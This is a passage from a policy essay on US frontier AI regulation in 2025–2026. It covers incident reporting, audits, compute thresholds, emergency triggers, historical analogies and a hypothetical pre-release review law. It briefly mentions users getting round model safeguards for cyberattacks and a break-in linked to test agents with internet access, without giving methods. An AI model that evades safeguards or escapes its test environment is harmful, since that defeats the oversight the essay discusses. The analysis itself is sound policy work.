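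Companies have good reason to interpret such definitions narrowly. When California later sued OpenAI, it used the incidents that the company had disclosed. Aviation regulators offer limited immunity to people who report safety problems, which encourages reporting. But a similar promise to AI developers would make it harder to punish the worst conduct. Even compulsory reporting systems can miss many incidents, and Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance in medicine.

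Employees can reveal what a company does not disclose. SB 1047 would have protected staff, contractors and unpaid advisers who took reasonable concerns to the attorney general or the labour commissioner. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats whistleblower protection as part of the minimum governments need, along with compulsory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of AI hardware. Protection costs little, but it would have helped before the Hugging Face break-in only if someone at OpenAI had noticed the weakness and wanted to report it.

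Under SB 1047, auditors would have examined a developer's internal controls whether or not an employee came forward. A good auditor might have asked whether test agents could reach the internet. But the duty to hire an auditor would have begun in January 2026, and the state would have had until January 2027 to write binding rules for audits, so the first auditors might have had to choose their own standards. People who commented on a draft of the California report also warned that AI auditing was immature and had few agreed methods.

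Under SB 1047, the developer would have chosen and paid its own auditor, which could have made the auditor too lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the government instead use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the evaluations under the June 2026 order. These centres already work for the defence department and take no money from the developers. The article also notes that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the government can catch a mistake.

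### Plans agreed before an emergency

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) wrote three scenarios in *AI Emergency Preparedness* and asked how the US government would detect and handle each. They made ten recommendations, including a hotline staffed by AI experts, regular interviews with developers' employees, a dedicated emergency unit, and drills. They also suggested agreeing on "triggers" that would put a response plan into action. An administration could have done most of this without new legislation. The main exception was their proposal to station inspectors inside AI companies, as regulators do at nuclear plants. That would have needed the companies' consent or a new law.

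In one scenario, users find a way round the safeguards of a publicly released model and use it to develop biological weapons. Amazon reported a similar problem with Fable 5, involving cyberattacks rather than biological weapons. A plan for that scenario could have set out which tests officials should run first, whom they should consult and how serious a flaw had to be to justify withdrawal.

A badly chosen trigger could have made things worse. The plan might, for example, have called for withdrawing any model that could write code to exploit a known flaw. Every model in Anthropic's comparison could do that for the flaw in Amazon's report, so officials would have had to withdraw much of the market or ignore their own plan. A better trigger would be based on how much a model adds to what attackers can already do. Measuring that takes longer, which is a problem in an emergency unless testers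 have already prepared the comparison.

### Rules aimed at the technique of the day

Compute thresholds show why legislators might prefer to wait. A legislator who acts before a danger appears has to define the target by something officials can already measure. In 2023 and 2024, the obvious choice was the computing power used in training, because the largest models had been the most capable. President Biden's order and SB 1047 both set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

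Seventeen days before Newsom's veto, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. A threshold based on training compute does not count the computing power used for that reasoning. Bommasani and colleagues add that R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed that building a model of a given ability took less computing power than before.

A threshold based on training computation can fail within a few years. Suppose that a dangerous ability first appears in models that take 4 × 10^26 operations to train, and that the computation needed for it halves every year. After two years a developer would need only 10^26 operations, the law's threshold, and from then on the law would not cover new models with that ability. Bommasani and colleagues estimate that training computation for leading models grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a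 type of model that takes 2.5 × 10^25 operations today would reach the threshold in a year, and the law would then apply to it even if it were harmless.

Wiener's bill had a partial remedy, since a state agency would have updated the threshold for the number of operations every year from 2027. But the agency could not have changed the $100 million minimum cost, which was fixed in the statute and would have risen with inflation. A dangerous model that cost $20 million to train from scratch would have stayed outside the law however low the agency set the operations threshold.

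The objection is that an outdated rule can do harm as well as waste effort. It can last for decades, as the 1958 food additive ban did, and it burdens the companies it covers and gives an advantage to those it misses. Legislators may believe they have dealt with the problem and move on, and the public may feel safer than it is. In the earlier inequality for early action, such a rule has a low q, the chance that it is well aimed, and its cost to society continues. On this view, a government that waits until it understands the technology may do better than one that acts first.

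Supporters of early action can reply that duties to measure and report, the process rules that Casper and colleagues favour, stay useful for longer than technical limits. SB 1047 defined an incident partly as a model acting without a user's request, and that definition fitted agents that did not exist in 2024. Incident reporting also lets a regulator learn of harms that nobody had listed in advance.

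The reply is only partly right, because a law that requires reporting still has to define who must report. SB 53 is mostly about disclosure, but it uses the same 10^26 threshold, so developers below it have nothing to report. Its heavier duties also depend on a company's revenue. Bommasani and colleagues had advised against general thresholds based on company size, because small developers such as DeepSeek can build influential models.

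Lawmakers who want duties to begin before training have little alternative to basing them on computing power. A developer can estimate it in advance, whereas test results are available only after training and user numbers only after release. Bommasani and colleagues recommend using computing power, if at all, as an easy first filter, followed by tests or evidence of a model's impact. Similarly, the EU AI Act lets the regulator also consider a model's test results or whether it has at least 10,000 business users, and a scientific panel can raise an alert about a model below the computing-power threshold.

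Measurements also go out of date. In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark suggested tracking progress on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, and SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks. A law that required developers to report their scores on those tests would be almost useless now. A reporting duty stays useful only if the law states its purpose, such as measuring how much models help with cyberattacks, and lets an office choose and update the tests. That office would need the money and experts that CAISI has lacked.

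Duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers therefore seem the safest to legislate early. Duties to report capabilities are riskier, and a fixed technical limit needs regular revision from the start.

### Where the historical comparisons fail

Bommasani and colleagues argue for early action mainly by citing three cases in which action came too late: internet security, tobacco and climate change. They acknowledge that no two technologies are the same and do not accuse AI companies of behaving like tobacco companies.

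The US Defense Department built the early internet for a small group of trusted users, and its weak security later became hard to fix. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the connected machines. It spread out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. Researchers had been warning about computer security since at least 1976. But the government had control over that network's design that it does not have over frontier models. The open design also helped the internet grow, so nobody knows how much a strict security standard in the 1970s would have slowed it. Bommasani and colleagues estimate that the missed opportunity costs millions of dollars a year, but they also cite consumer losses of 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, which would be at least hundreds of billions. Better early design would have prevented only some of those losses.

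Tobacco is a stronger case for disclosure. Good evidence linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, while companies hid their own research and funded efforts to cast doubt on the link. The first American rule, in 1966, required one mild warning sentence on each packet. Under a 1998 settlement, the companies had to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. However, cigarettes changed slowly, so a good rule from 1955 would still have suited them decades later. Some commenters on the draft report also noted that AI companies are more open than the tobacco companies were, because they publish safety reports and frameworks.

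Oil companies forecast global warming fairly accurately from the 1970s while telling the public that the science was uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues argue that independent assessment could have led to better policy. But they report that the companies' findings agreed with independent academic work. Governments could have learned of the danger without seeing the secret research, so a disclosure law might have changed less than the comparison with AI implies. Climate scientists could rely on well-understood physics, but nobody has an equally reliable theory of how AI will cause harm.

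The more encouraging examples have a different weakness. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars from 1968. Regulators were requiring a cheap device that already worked and did not stop the car from working, and frontier AI has no equivalent yet.

The choice of cases also favours early action. Bommasani and colleagues looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, which is a sensible way to study missed opportunities but cannot show how often early rules help. Some commenters asked for examples of failed policy, and the 1958 food additive ban would have been a good one. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds the case of nuclear power, which the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back for decades. This case may appeal to people who dislike regulation, because it shows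 that an industry can lose a great deal when a government fails to prevent a disaster.

### A review law before Mythos

An invented law can show how much earlier action might have changed in 2026. Suppose that Congress had passed it in 2025 and that it was in force by January 2026, with these provisions:

1. A developer must give CAISI any model with strong cyber abilities 30 days before anyone outside the company uses it.
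2. CAISI compares the model with those already available and warns the agencies that protect infrastructure.
3. The developer may release the model after 30 days unless the Commerce Department finds, in writing, that it is too dangerous.
4. The department needs the same kind of finding to suspend a model after release, and a court can review it.
5. Officials may not use export controls to block a model for the same reason.

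Without the last provision, the department could simply have used export controls instead, as it did in June 2026.

Anthropic would have had to submit Mythos Preview by 8 March, a month before it announced the model. It would presumably still have restricted the release, since that was its own decision. CISA would have known about the model from the start, whereas in fact it still lacked access weeks after the release. The extra month would have helped, but not decisively, because repairs are slow.

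The review of Fable 5 would have begun by 10 May and probably ended in approval, given CAISI's reported opinion of the safeguards. A 30-day review might have found the flaw that Amazon's researchers discovered, but no test can cover every way of wording a request.

The law would have made more difference on 12 June. Officials would have had to compare Fable 5 with other models before suspending it, and Anthropic's results suggest that the examples in Amazon's report would not have justified a suspension. Anthropic would most likely have added its new classifier while the model stayed available. If officials had good classified evidence that a China-linked group was using Mythos, they might still have made the finding and suspended the models.

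The law could have delayed GPT-5.6 for longer. OpenAI waited 12 days after its limited launch for approval to release the model widely. If it had submitted the model only on the day of the limited launch, a 30-day review would have lasted until 26 July, 18 days after the actual approval. Submitting it by 27 May would have allowed the open launch that OpenAI had planned. In either case, customers would have known the latest date the review could end.

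The law would not have stopped the Chinese developers of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 from releasing the models' weights. It also would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because a review tied to release does not apply to a company's own testing.

Even the favourable results depend on Congress choosing the right danger. In 2025 it might have written a law about biological weapons that left out cyberattacks. The results also depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish within 30 days, and on an administration in a bitter dispute with Anthropic applying the law fairly. A court could have corrected an unfair decision, but perhaps not within the 18 days that the real controls lasted.

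### Where the political camps agree

By 2026 politicians in both parties wanted a stronger CAISI. Obernolte's bill had five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week after he introduced it. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, thought the funding should perhaps be higher than the amendments proposed, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported $100 million. The committee also accepted a Democratic amendment that asks CAISI to follow trends in AI systems that do AI research by themselves, according to the committee's record. *The Closing Window* calls for close attention to the same development.

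The Trump administration moved in the same direction. In January 2026, Kratsios supported a permanent CAISI but wanted it to focus on standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. In July, a day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, he spoke in favour of more resources for testing models.

CNAS and *The Closing Window* agree less on what should be compulsory. CNAS accepts the administration's preference for light regulation and would leave testing voluntary for now. It asks officials to prepare a plan for mandatory testing and information sharing in case companies stop cooperating, and asks Congress to protect whistleblowers. *The Closing Window* would make reporting compulsory now, so that governments know when to restrain development. The CNAS approach is easier to adopt, but it still needs Congress to act quickly if companies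 stop cooperating.

The sharpest disagreement is about state laws. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A single national rule would spare developers from conflicting duties, and the draft includes some provisions on frontier safety. But at METR's fastest rate, AI capabilities would double about 12 times in three years, which is a long time to suspend state laws if the federal rules turn out to be weak. The tobacco case is a warning, because weak federal rules on cigarettes displaced stronger state ones.

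Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that, after the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 elections, incoming committee leaders have promised many investigations but the AI agenda is still unclear. They think the states may move faster than Congress, since Democrats also took full control of six more state governments. A three-year federal override of state laws would therefore probably block more new laws now than when Obernolte and Trahan proposed it in June.
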